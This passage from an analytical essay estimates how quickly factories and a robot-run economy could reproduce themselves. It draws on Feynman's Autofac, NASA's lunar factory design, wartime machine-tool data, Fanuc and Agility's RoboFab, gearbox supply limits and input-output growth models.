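At full size, the robot-run shop would take about 25 weeks to copy itself, for a mass ratio of two. This is the better figure for existing industry, because large parts need large machines. Feynman shrinks the shop because small differences in copying time compound. Starting from one of each, he calculates that there would be 50 tonnes of Autofacs and 25 tonnes of full-size shops after one year, and 50,000 tonnes and 100 tonnes after two. An Autofac is useless until it is complete, so its doubling time is the full copying time T, not 0.69T.

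Both versions leave out most of the supply chain. To make a 50 kg copy, an Autofac takes in 60 kg of supplies: 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. Some of the steel arrives as castings already close to their final shape.

Several readers thought that most of the difficulty lay in making these supplies. One said that the bits used to drill and mill steel wear out and are a major cost. Feynman replied that machinists used to make such tools from steel, and that the shop could soften a worn cutter, sharpen it and harden it again. Another reader answered that the steel for these tools contains uncommon metals, and that factories buy carbide cutters because they are worth the money. Feynman's reply also weakens his time estimate. He inferred the labour from the prices of machines that factories make with modern cutters, so a shop that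 went back to slower tools would need more than a year.

A reader also objected that industry uses a huge number of alloys, and that a substitute can cost three to ten times as much as the right one. Feynman doubted that the differences are usually so large and thought about six alloys would do. The same reader noted that a motor's core is a stack of thin steel plates, which specialised plants cut by the thousand, and that milling each plate separately would take far too long. Feynman agreed that milling them would make no sense and proposed rolling the steel into sheet inside the shop. The shop would still need a way to cut the plates from the sheet.

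Feynman did not try to make the electronics. They are a trivial share of the weight, but one reader suggested measuring the supplies by their sale value or by the number of people needed to make them. Feynman conceded that the parts other than steel are far more valuable per kilogram. His five-week figure is therefore an estimate of how fast a shop can shape and assemble metal when the rest of the economy supplies the castings and the chips.

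### Adding up the stages

The NASA team's 1980 design for a lunar factory tried to cover every stage, from digging up soil to assembling machines. The team assumed a copying time of one year, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) call a "trial" figure, so the 100-tonne factory had to make 100 tonnes of equipment a year. The team chose that weight partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried it, and partly because NASA's administrator had already used it in speeches.

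The team then estimated how much equipment each stage would need to keep up that rate. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the study's report, lists the weights. Dividing each stage's weight by 100 tonnes a year gives its contribution to T.

| Stage | Equipment (tonnes) | Yearly output per tonne of equipment (tonnes) | Contribution to T (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 4.4 | 23 | 0.5 |
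| Extracting metals and chemicals | 15.3–76.4 | 1.3–6.5 | 1.8–9.2 |
| Casting and machining | 0.1–20.4 | 5–730 | 0.02–2.4 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 | 14–16 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Solar power | 22 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Paving the factory floor | 12 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Computers and navigation | 3.2 | 31 | 0.4 |
| Whole factory | 63–146 | 0.7–1.6 | 7.6–17.5 |

So the assumed year falls within the range that the team's more detailed estimates imply, but that range is wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the extraction step, which uses acid to separate metals from ordinary lunar soil, whereas industry on Earth starts from much richer ores.

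The low figure for casting and machining is hard to believe, since 137 kg of equipment would have to shape 730 times its own weight in a year. An appendix to the report, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes that the factory has a million parts averaging 100 grams each. One robot would make moulds for all of them, a hundred at a time, at 30 seconds per part. The team worked out that speed from the deadline. Nobody had built such a robot, but the team judged the speed feasible because most parts would be simple or have ready-made patterns.

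Feynman's full-size shop has a mass ratio of two, so 50 tonnes of such shops would make and assemble 100 tonnes of equipment a year. This is more cautious than the team's figures for casting, machining and assembly, and using it instead gives a T of 1.1 to 1.7 years.

The totals leave out the chip-making plant, which the appendix puts at 7 tonnes. Including it would lengthen T by less than a month, but that estimate may be far too low. A reader of Feynman's post noted that even 1980s chips needed a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure materials.

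All these times are also in working months. In a growth table in the same chapter, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar panels are dark for half of every lunar month, so the lunar factory would take about two calendar years to copy itself. In the same table, ten working years after landing there are 512 factories if each builds its own copy alone, and 12,367 if all of them work together on one copy at a time. The number is higher with cooperation because the stock grows by a factor of 2.7 each working year instead of two.

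Bulk materials add little to T in these designs. The appendix cites a plan for a lunar fibreglass plant that weighs 111 tonnes and makes 9,100 tonnes a year, or its own weight every four and a half days. It also cites a furnace that holds only 5 kg of metal but melts 30 kg an hour, about 260 tonnes a year if it never stops. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch of steel is a cubic metre and that a mill could make five batches a day. That would be about 14,000 tonnes a year. Such a mill would have to weigh about 1,000 tonnes to add one month to an Autofac's copying time.

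Power is a larger burden. NASA's solar roof weighs 22 tonnes and supplies 1.7 megawatts, or about 13 kg per kilowatt. An Autofac uses 3 kilowatts continuously, so even a power supply this light would weigh 39 kg, nearly as much as the Autofac itself. If the Autofac also had to build its power supply, at the same rate as its other parts, copying itself would take nine weeks instead of five. Solar panels on Earth would have to be heavier per kilowatt, because they receive less sunlight and must withstand wind.

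### A car plant's weight in cars

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. It gives this as one reason to think that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself as quickly.

The calculation behind the claim uses Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year weighing about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The scenario estimates the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and the plant would make its own weight in cars about every five months. The scenario adds that a low factory is probably lighter per square foot than a skyscraper, which would make the time shorter.

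The claim depends little on how well a skyscraper represents a car plant. To weigh as much as the cars it makes in a year, the plant would have to be two and a half times as heavy per square foot as the Empire State Building, equivalent to a solid concrete slab 1.4 metres thick under the whole plant.

The estimate covers the building but not the machinery. Feynman's full-size shop offers a rough guide to the machinery's weight. It holds 6,250 kg of equipment in a five-metre cube, or 250 kg per square metre of floor. At that density, the Shanghai plant would contain about 115,000 tons of equipment. The plant would then take a little under six months to make cars weighing as much as its building and equipment together, and four weeks to match the equipment alone. If a car plant's presses and conveyors weigh twice as much per square metre of floor, the four weeks become eight, and the claim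 still holds.

However, this does not mean that a car plant could build another car plant in six months. On these figures, the building accounts for five-sixths of the plant's weight, and a car plant does not make buildings. It also gets most of its cars' materials, such as steel, glass and tyres, from suppliers, so the four or eight weeks cover only the last stage of production. A tonne of stamping press or welding robot probably also takes more work to make than a tonne of car, because factories make far fewer presses and robots than cars. The comparison is most useful for humanoid robots, which contain much the same parts as cars.

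### Do smaller factories copy themselves faster?

Feynman's argument for shrinking the shop is a version of a more general rule. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Freitas and Merkle tested whether machines follow the same pattern. They plotted reproduction time against mass for 126 species and nine self-copying machines, most of them only proposals, and fitted the line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

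where t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. A 1 kg organism or machine should take about seven months. Because time rises with the fourth root of mass, one that weighs sixteen times as much should take twice as long. A bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kg should take 53 minutes.

One of the nine designs comes from Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, physicists who proposed in 1995 to cover deserts with self-copying solar power stations. Small robots called auxons would scrape up soil, carry it to electric ovens that extract its metals and silicon, and build more robots and solar panels from them. The ovens would run at up to 2,300 °C, so energy would largely determine how fast the colony grew. According to Freitas and Merkle, the number of robots would double every three to six months, but Lackner and Wendt did not show that the colony could obtain every material it needed. *Robot, Build Thyself*,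 Bass's magazine profile of the pair, makes clear that they were not drawing up blueprints for actual robots either.

The table compares these designs with the line. The last row is an earlier proposal by Freitas for a space probe that would copy itself at other stars.

| Design | Mass | Proposed time | Time on the line | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's robots | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months | 3 times faster |
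| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 1.5 years | 15 times faster |
| Feynman's full-size robot shop | 6,250 kg | 25 weeks | 5 years | 10 times faster |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years | 10 times faster |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years | 4 times slower |

Freitas and Merkle describe the probe, the lunar factory and the auxons as close to the line. A tenfold gap looks small on a chart that covers nearly twenty powers of ten in mass, but it is the difference between doubling in one year and doubling in ten. If the lunar factory's working year takes two calendar years, the factory is only five times faster than the line.

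The auxons' position relative to the line depends on whether one weighs a single robot or the whole colony. A 20 kg robot cannot copy itself without the rest of the colony, which includes ovens, tracks and solar panels. Bass describes a first colony the size of a football field, and the design calls for about one robot per ten square metres, so the robots alone would weigh about 11 tonnes. The line gives nearly six years for that mass, which would make the colony fifteen times faster than the line predicts.

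The same problem rules out using the line for industry as a whole. For ten billion tonnes of equipment, the line gives a doubling time of a thousand years, yet national economies have recently doubled in about thirty. Industry consists of many plants working side by side, and a thousand workshops can double as quickly as one. The relevant mass is that of the smallest set of machines that can make all its own parts, and nobody knows what that mass is.

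There is also no strong reason to expect machines to follow the fourth root. Freitas and Merkle attribute that pattern in living things to the branching networks that carry energy and materials. For machines of one design, they expect copying time to be proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass. Feynman assumes the same. Making his shop 125 times lighter cuts its copying time from 25 weeks to five, compared with seven and a half under the fourth root.

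Shrinking a factory stops working when some part of its process reaches a minimum size. Feynman chose a cubic metre for his Autofac because anything smaller would need watchmakers' techniques, and even at that size, his steel mill would have to serve thousands of Autofacs. The NASA team estimated that an acid-extraction plant must weigh at least about a tonne, and its design included two of 1.25 tonnes each. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, proposed launching only a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. At the NASA team's rate, that growth would take 2.3 working years. But a tenth-scale version of the NASA design would have only 250 kg of extraction plant, well below the one-tonne minimum, so the seed would need a different process or would have to devote an unusually large share of its weight to extraction.

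### Steel already in machinery

Another possible check is to divide the steel in all the world's machinery by the steel that goes into new machinery each year. The result depends mainly on how long machines last, so it is a poor estimate of T for industry as a whole. Suppose every machine lasts twenty years and the total stock grows by 3% a year. New machines must then equal 6.6% of the stock each year, and the ratio is fifteen years. It would still be fifteen years if machine makers could work ten times faster but received no more orders.

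Most machinery makes things other than machinery, such as food, clothes and electricity for homes. If a tenth of it, including the necessary mines and steelworks, made all the new machines, that tenth would produce its own weight in a year and a half. If it were a twentieth, it would take nine months. Calculating a self-production time from the ratio of stock to flow therefore also requires an estimate of how much of the world's equipment is used to make more equipment.

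## Machine tools, car plants and robot makers: three worked cases

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or press metal into shape, such as lathes, grinders and punch presses. They make parts for nearly every other machine, including other machine tools. Surviving figures from the American industry of the 1940s are enough to estimate how quickly tool builders could have re-equipped their own plants. Car plants and robot factories make much less of their own equipment.

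### Machine tools

American metalworking plants had 896,000 machine tools at the start of 1940, as Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) report in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*. Rosenblatt (2018), in a popular history of the war economy, puts output at 34,000 tools in 1938 and 307,000 in 1942. At the 1938 rate, remaking the whole 1940 stock would have taken 26 years. At the 1942 rate, remaking the stock, which had grown by then, would have taken about four years.

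But most of these tools made cars, guns and aircraft engines. The tool builders' own T depends on how many tools they used themselves, which can be roughly estimated from their employment. They employed 43,000 people in 1939 and 110,000 in 1941, according to TIME's *MANUFACTURING*. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), by the US Senate Select Committee on Small Business, describes two small metalworking firms, one with 36 machines and 144 employees, the other with 38 machines and formerly 50 employees. If tool builders had between a quarter of a machine and one machine per worker, they used 28,000 to 110,000 tools in 1941. That was roughly 3–11% of the country's stock, close to the 5% or 10% assumed for all machinery in the steel example.

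Machine tool deliveries peaked at $1.54 billion in 1942, or about $5,000 per tool. At that price, the roughly $800 million of tools that builders delivered in 1941 came to about 160,000 machines. At that rate, builders took two to eight months to make as many tools as they had in use. The same calculation for 1939 gives three to thirteen months.

The Senate committee's figures make the upper end of these ranges unlikely. The average tool builder had about $800,000 invested and 200 to 250 employees. One $5,000 tool per worker would have cost more than the firm's total investment, although firms may have bought some tools second-hand or valued old ones below their replacement cost. One tool for every two workers would have cost about 70% of the investment. That ratio implies a T of about four months in 1941.

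That covers only the tools. In normal times the industry's 300 or so firms sold about $300 million of machines a year, or $1 million per firm. At that rate, an average firm's sales equalled its whole investment in a little under ten months. If a third of its revenue went to suppliers, its ratio of capital to value added was 1.2 years, the same as the earlier estimate for today's American machinery industry excluding intellectual property.

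Machine counts can also mislead when the machines differ in size. The Bullard Company of Connecticut, which made large vertical lathes, had 3,560 employees in early 1952 and was finishing about 930 machines a year. With one tool for every two workers, it would have needed almost two years to make as many machines as it used. But one of its main models sold for about $38,000. An average tool probably cost about $10,000 by then, since one buyer told the committee that prices had doubled since 1945. Measured by value, Bullard's T for tools falls to six months.

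Bullard's wartime lathe had about 300 parts, and its 1952 successor had about 850. Modern computer-controlled machines also contain sensors and electronics that a 1940s tool builder could not have made, so the wartime T may be too short for today's tools. On the other hand, American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change* estimates that better cutting materials and stiffer machines eventually made machining at least three times as fast as during the war.

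Much of what Bullard bought was heavy and simple. Its steel allotment for the first quarter of 1952 was about 15 tons for each machine it finished. The main motor and starter of its 42-inch lathe cost $946, or 2.5% of the lathe's $38,000 price. A tool builder could therefore do most of the skilled work of making its own equipment, as long as a steel industry supplied the steel.

Delivery times are a poor guide to T. A machine tool took six to twelve months to build in the early 1950s, but each plant built many at once. Customers also waited in a queue, whose length depended on how many orders had come in as well as on how fast the plant worked. In early 1952 the industry's unfilled orders equalled 17 months of output, down from 23 months the previous July. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland lathe maker, had orders for 2,982 machines and was finishing 213 a month.

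The building time counts as a construction lag. Suppose T is four months, a machine takes nine months to build, and builders add materials evenly throughout. The lag equation then gives a doubling time of about five months for the tools alone, but only if the builders keep every tool they make.

### What happened when America needed more tools

During the Second World War, machine tool builders kept only a small share of their output for their own use, yet production doubled about once a year. The table combines figures from Ristuccia and Tooze, the Senate committee, TIME's report on the industry and the trade association figures in TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*.

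| Year | US machine-tool deliveries ($ million) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–38 average | 100 | – |
| 1939 | 200 | – |
| 1940 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 775–840 | 1.7–1.9 |
| 1942 | 1,540 | 1.8–2.0 |

Machine-tool output rose 7.7-fold in three years. A December 1942 newspaper report, *Machine Tools* (Papers Past), cites a War Production Board claim that output was fifteen times the 1939 level. The dollar figures match that claim only if the starting point is the Depression average of $100 million.

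Growth then stopped, and American Machinist dates the peak to 1942. Builders still had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders that December, but lending to the industry by the government's Defense Plant Corporation fell from $1.3 billion in 1942 to $223 million in 1943, according to Rosenblatt. Falling demand is therefore a likelier explanation for the halt than any limit on how fast machine tools could be used to make more of them.

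The builders' plants grew much more slowly than their output. TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reported that sales more than doubled in 1940 while floor space increased by 30%. Deliveries per worker rose by about 60% between 1939 and 1941. Builders used idle capacity, ran extra shifts and subcontracted some work.

Most new machine tools went to other industries. At one tool for every two workers, the 67,000 people whom builders hired between 1939 and 1941 would have needed about 34,000 tools. That was 13% of the roughly 250,000 the industry made in 1940 and 1941, and the share would be lower if many recruits worked second shifts on existing machines. With a T of four months, reinvesting 13% of output would double the builders' stock of tools only about every two years. Output grew faster than that because builders also used their plants more fully.

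The country's stock of tools grew to 1,518,000 by the end of 1944, a rate that would double it every 6.6 years. The share less than ten years old rose from 28% to 62%, according to American Machinist. These figures imply that factories installed at least 690,000 new tools in five years, about 70,000 of which replaced tools that had gone out of use.

Output depended as much on how heavily the machines were used as on how many there were. Ristuccia and Tooze find that American metalworking output per machine tool rose by 131% between 1939 and 1944. In Germany, where rearmament had put far more of the machines to work before the war, it rose by only 28%. Better designs also helped. Rosenblatt mentions a special drilling machine that cut one job on an aircraft-engine crankcase from 132 minutes to 23.

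The Korean War is a second test, this time with a policy that favoured reinvestment. Monthly shipments rose from about $25 million in July 1950 to $48 million a year later, doubling in about 13 months. In August 1951 the government gave tool builders top priority for new tools in their own plants. By January 1952 shipments had reached $86 million, having grown since July at a rate that would double them in about seven months.

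Besides granting the priority, the government relaxed price controls, guaranteed supplies of steel and placed more than $1 billion of advance orders. The industry was also recovering from a slump. Bullard made 15 machines in June 1950, compared with 300 a month at its wartime peak. The seven-month figure therefore shows how fast a depressed industry can raise output, but it is weak evidence of how fast builders could have kept adding new plants.

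The need to train and keep skilled workers held back the machine-tool builders, but it might not hold back robot-run factories. Warner & Swasey hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of 1950, but it had only 600 production workers to train them, and overall efficiency fell by more than a third. Bullard hired about 2,870 people in the fourteen months to February 1952 and lost about 1,470. Training could be copied from one robot to another, and robots would not quit, but the factories would still need machine tools such as lathes.

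### Car plants

A car plant's equipment includes presses, welding robots, conveyors and paint ovens, and an engine plant adds many machine tools. A car plant makes almost none of this equipment itself, so its output shows only how fast it can produce goods that resemble some kinds of equipment.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot of floor space per year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 0.17, based on the earlier figures.

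Suppose a plant with the average density costs $1,000 per square foot, including machinery, and its cars sell for $30,000. It needs $10,000 of investment for each car it can build per year, so its sales match that investment in four months. But if suppliers account for four-fifths of the price, the plant itself adds only $6,000 per car, and T becomes 20 months. The choice between sales and value added changes the answer fivefold, so it matters more here than the $1,000 figure, which is invented.

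The American vehicle industry, including parts makers, has a ratio of about 0.9 years excluding intellectual property, according to the earlier estimate from national accounts. This figure covers more of the supply chain, but the parts makers produce parts for cars, not for presses.

Wartime conversions show how much equipment such plants get from elsewhere. Rosenblatt reports that two government-built factories run by Studebaker, a car company, needed 3,500 machine tools each, and a third factory needed 13,000. In 1942, US tool builders made 3,500 tools about every four days and 13,000 about every two weeks.

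Car makers can produce some of their own equipment when they have to. In 1952 Buick needed 1,984 machine tools for a pilot line to make jet engines, and had received 507. A pilot line has roughly one tool of each type. Buick's manufacturing manager told the Senate committee that the company could improvise and use its own toolroom, but that it could not do without another 125 tools, some of which would not arrive until 1954. So Buick could work around more than nine-tenths of the missing tools, at least for a pilot line, but the other 125 could still delay the whole project.

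A car company can also switch to making machine tools, but not cheaply. In September 1951 the government arranged for Fisher Body, the General Motors division that made car bodies, to build 757 of Bullard's 42-inch lathes. The first ones were to cost about $90,000 each, compared with about $38,000 from Bullard's own plant. In February 1952, when Fisher was within a few weeks of delivering the first lathe, the government cancelled the order because the Air Force no longer needed the machines. Part of the extra cost was presumably for new tooling, which would not have had to be bought again for later lathes. Even so, Fisher's capacity for making car bodies was clearly worth less when used to make lathes.

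Humanoid robots are a closer match for a car plant's skills, but estimates of how many a plant could make differ about twentyfold depending on whether they are based on weight or floor area. A plant that makes 100,000 two-tonne cars a year produces 200,000 tonnes of machinery, the weight of two million 100 kg robots. At Denain and Rivière's estimate of about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, the plant's million square feet would produce only about 90,000.

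The weight comparison overestimates how many robots a car plant could make, because a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. The floor-space comparison may underestimate it, because it relies on the plans of a single young factory, while carmakers have had a century to learn how to use floor space efficiently. The two estimates differ by more than twentyfold, so we can't work out how quickly industry could make robots from a car plant's output alone.

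### Fanuc's robot-built robots

Fanuc makes an unusually large share of the types of equipment it uses. It sells industrial robots, electronic controls, small machining centres and plastic-moulding machines, and uses its own products in its plants. Fabricating and Metalworking's *FANUC Announces Production of 750,000th Robot* (2021) describes fully automated factories that can produce 11,000 robots a month.

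Fanuc describes its factories more modestly in its *Introduction of Factories*. It says robots do all the assembly and testing of servo amplifiers, the units that power a robot's motors. Robots also cast, machine and paint parts, and the machining plants can run unmanned through nights and weekends. Fanuc's moulding machines make plastic parts for its motors and controls. But people still work beside robots to assemble the spindles of its machining centres and the heavy parts of its moulding machines. Fanuc says that transport and testing are automatic in its robot factory, but does not claim that robots do all the assembly there.

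The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *FANUC produces 750000th robot* that Fanuc was actually making about 8,000 robots a month and had thousands of robots working in its factories. Even if the factories use as many as 10,000, Fanuc could build that many new ones in about five weeks, or four at full capacity.

This self-production time covers only the robots. For a second set of factories, Fanuc would also have to make or buy the machine tools the robots load, the casting machines they tend and the buildings they work in. Robots are also only part of what the factories make, so a complete calculation would have to count Fanuc's controls and machining centres as output too. That calculation needs the value of the plants and of everything they produce, and a count of robots can't substitute for either.

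Fanuc's growth had little to do with how fast robots could build robots. *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* (Robotics & Automation News, 2017) reported that a new factory would raise monthly capacity from 6,000 to 11,000 robots in August 2018. Fanuc took about 43 months to make its next 250,000 robots, reaching 750,000 in mid-2021. It averaged 5,800 robots a month over that period, less than its old capacity.

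The robot industry as a whole looks similar. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories worldwide made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, and that output was doubling only every eight years. Fanuc's robots could make as many robots as Fanuc was using within weeks, but demand was limited. A slow-growing industry may therefore have a short T, as the tool builders did before the war.

### RoboFab and its 500 workers

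Humanoid robots could in principle fill the jobs that remain on a robot line. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. It began production in a 16,000-square-foot converted warehouse, then moved to a larger plant in Salem, Oregon. Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023) said the 70,000-square-foot plant would be able to make more than 10,000 robots a year and employ more than 500 people at full capacity. Salem Reporter's *Salem factory will start producing humanoid robots by the end of the year* (2024) gives the same plan.

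At its target of 10,000 robots a year, RoboFab would take 18 days to make 500 robots, enough to replace its workforce if each robot could do one worker's job. Denain and Rivière think the target is slightly overstated and assume 60% of it, which would lengthen the time to a month.

Actual production is much lower, at an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year, so making 500 would take between one year and more than three. That range probably overstates how long RoboFab would take to build one robot for each of its current workers, because it compares present output with the workforce planned for full production. The 18-day figure is also hypothetical because Agility planned for Digit to move, load and unload containers in the factory, as it does for customers, while people did the rest.

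Neither figure includes the machines, the building or the suppliers. The target implies 0.05 years of work per robot at RoboFab, or about 100 hours. The whole supply chain uses much more. If a robot costs $100,000 to make, labour accounts for half of that (roughly Forethought's assumption) and a year of work costs $70,000, each robot takes about 0.7 years of work, only 7% of it at RoboFab. For a $30,000 robot, the total would be about 0.2 years and RoboFab's share nearly a quarter.

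Even if robots did every job from mining to final testing, a robot workforce that worked the hours people do now would need 2.5 to 8.5 months to reproduce itself. Working around the clock could cut this to a quarter, if the robots had enough equipment to use. If they also had to reproduce that equipment, the time at present working hours would be 1.6 to 2.0 years, which is the money-based estimate for a robot and its workplace.

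Humanoid production is growing faster than any of this suggests. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. But people built those robots, using parts and machinery from much larger industries. A small industry can grow for years by drawing on the rest of the economy, whatever its own T. Denain and Rivière also warn that the pace may not last, because most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots, which more customers buy for practical uses, reached about 81,000 in 2025 and were doubling every ten months.

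Staffing looks like a minor obstacle at larger scales. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. The factories would take one and a half to four and a half days to build as many robots as they have staff. At RoboFab's planned ratio of staff to output, they would need 500,000 people, but Denain and Rivière expect large plants to use labour more efficiently.

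### The gearbox limit

A robot factory can only assemble as many robots as it has parts for. The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. Denain and Rivière compared world production of each type of reducer with the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs.

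| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (for example, in thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (for example, in elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (for example, in wrists) | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The current supply of reducers therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 level. The true limit is lower, because robot arms and other machines also need reducers. More dexterous hands could lower it further. Tesla's current design for the Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. However, fingers use much smaller gearboxes, so they would mainly increase demand for strain wave gears, and many warehouse jobs don't require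 fingers.

In one of the study's scenarios, humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and then doubles every nine months. At that pace it would hit the cap around the end of 2028, though the cap should have risen by then. Under their current plans, reducer makers would produce at least twice today's output by 2028 and four times by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that a surge in demand would raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

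Over the three years their scenario allows, that would mean doubling reducer output every seven to eleven months. Reducers need micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, so they are much easier to make than chips, though they do require machines to cut and grind the gears. According to Ristuccia and Tooze, the number of gear-cutting machines in the United States rose from about 21,000 in 1940 to 55,000 at the start of 1945, and production grinders from 57,000 to 159,000. Both stocks grew faster than machine tools in general, but still took about three and a half years to double.

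Reducer makers could grow faster than that by buying a larger share of the tools which that industry already makes, since they now buy only a small share. An economy doubling everything could not rely on this, because the makers of motors, bearings and lathes would want the same gear cutters and grinders.

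## Counting the whole supply chain

In about four months, a tool builder could make as many machine tools as it used, because other firms kept sending it steel, motors and electricity. If every industry tried to double at once, the steelworks would need new rolling mills, the mines would need new trucks, and the tool builder would have to supply machine tools to the firms that make those mills and trucks. An economy can keep doubling only at a rate that all these industries can sustain together. Input-output tables make it possible to calculate that rate.

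### A workshop and its steelworks

The forty-machine workshop has $8 million of machines and a $2 million building. Each year it turns $1.5 million of supplies into $4 million of machines. Suppose the supplies and the building are made entirely of steel from a steelworks. For each dollar of steel it makes a year, the steelworks needs $1.60 of machines and 40 cents of steel structures. Suppose also that labour is free and nothing wears out.

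If both plants grow at the same rate g, two balances must hold:

machines made per year = g × machines in use

steel made per year = steel that goes into new machines + g × steel structures in use

A steelworks that makes only $1.5 million of steel a year has none left for buildings, so there is nowhere to put new machines. A larger steelworks leaves some steel for buildings, but it also needs more machines. The table shows the growth rate each balance allows, and the lower of the two rates limits overall growth.

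| Steel made per year ($ million) | Rate the machine supply allows | Rate the steel supply allows | Fastest growth for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The best size is an output of $2.5 million of steel a year. At that size, the two plants own $12 million of machines and $3 million of structures, and each year they add a third to both, so T is three years and the doubling time is 2.1 years. Counting only the workshop's own machines gave a T of two years and a doubling time of 1.4 years.

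The earlier estimate for the workshop and its suppliers was 3.25 years because it assumed they made only machines. Here, a fifth of the new capital is buildings. Producing $1 of buildings a year takes only $2 of equipment, compared with $3.25 for $1 of machines, so the average falls to three years.

Von Neumann's problem is the same, but with any number of goods and processes. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) defines the problem as finding the largest growth factor for which the total output of every good is at least that factor times the total input of that good. The factor is the same for all goods because if steel grew more slowly than machines, a shortage of steel would eventually slow the growth of machines too.

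### The general calculation

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but forecasting a normal economy over five years is much easier than forecasting one that doubles every year.

The full calculation needs three tables, or matrices. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output,

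- A lists the goods it uses up, such as the steel in a car;
- B lists the goods it holds as capital, such as presses and buildings;
- D lists the goods it needs each year to replace worn-out capital.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If households consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In words, industries must produce enough to cover the inputs they use up, the capital they replace and the capital they add. *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) gives Leontief's own version for a growing economy, which has the same form but includes repairs and replacements in A.

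Rearranging the equation gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The inverse matrix, (I − A − D)⁻¹, turns an order for goods into all the production behind it, including the ore for the steel and the power for the mine. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) has an example with two industries, in which a unit of manufactured goods directly uses up 0.2 units of farm output and 0.1 units of other manufactured goods. Once indirect uses are included, delivering one more unit to a final buyer takes 0.42 units of farm output and 1.25 of manufacturing. (The printed figures, 0.37 and 1.11, contain an arithmetic slip.)

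For the workshop and the steelworks, multiplying the inverse matrix by B gives this table:

| Total output required | For $1 more of machines a year | For $1 more of steel a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Steel | $1.25 | $1.00 |

The $1.25, for example, is 50 cents of steel for the building plus 75 cents of steel in $2 of machines. If yearly output is $4 million of machines and $2.5 million of steel, the table gives $12 million and $7.5 million, three times as much of each. If a matrix multiplies every output in a list by the same number, the list is an *eigenvector* and the number is its *eigenvalue*. Here the eigenvalue is 1/g, which is T when nothing wears out. The Perron–Frobenius theorem shows that when every industry depends on every other, directly or indirectly, only one mix of outputs is an eigenvector with no negative amounts.

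The same equation also gives the one set of prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit. This rate equals the maximum growth rate, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out in its third part, so economists often calculate the same number as a maximum profit rate. *Feasible Sets and the Transformation of Values* (2026) does so for an invented economy with three industries, whose equipment wears out at 8–12% a year. The production methods allow a profit rate of up to 45%, but only 12% is feasible once workers' consumption is included. Robots would remove that consumption from the cost of production but add their own.

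### The American economy in 398 sectors

*The AI Industrial Explosion* fills in the three tables with American data for 2017, the latest year for which the BEA has published detailed tables. Binder uses the 398 goods and services that have a matching industry.

The capital data are less detailed, because the BEA reports equipment and structures for only about 70 groups of industries. Each of the 398 sectors therefore gets its group's ratio of capital to sales. The BEA also divides each group's capital into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses, and Binder assigns each type to the sector that makes it. Each group has separate rates of wear for equipment and structures. Power companies' capital, which is mostly long-lived plant, loses about 3% of its value a year, while electronics makers' capital loses more than 15%.

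For public infrastructure, Binder divides $4.9 trillion of roads among industries by how much transport they buy, and $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems by how much they spend on utilities. Binder assigns the $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power stations and lines to the power industry.

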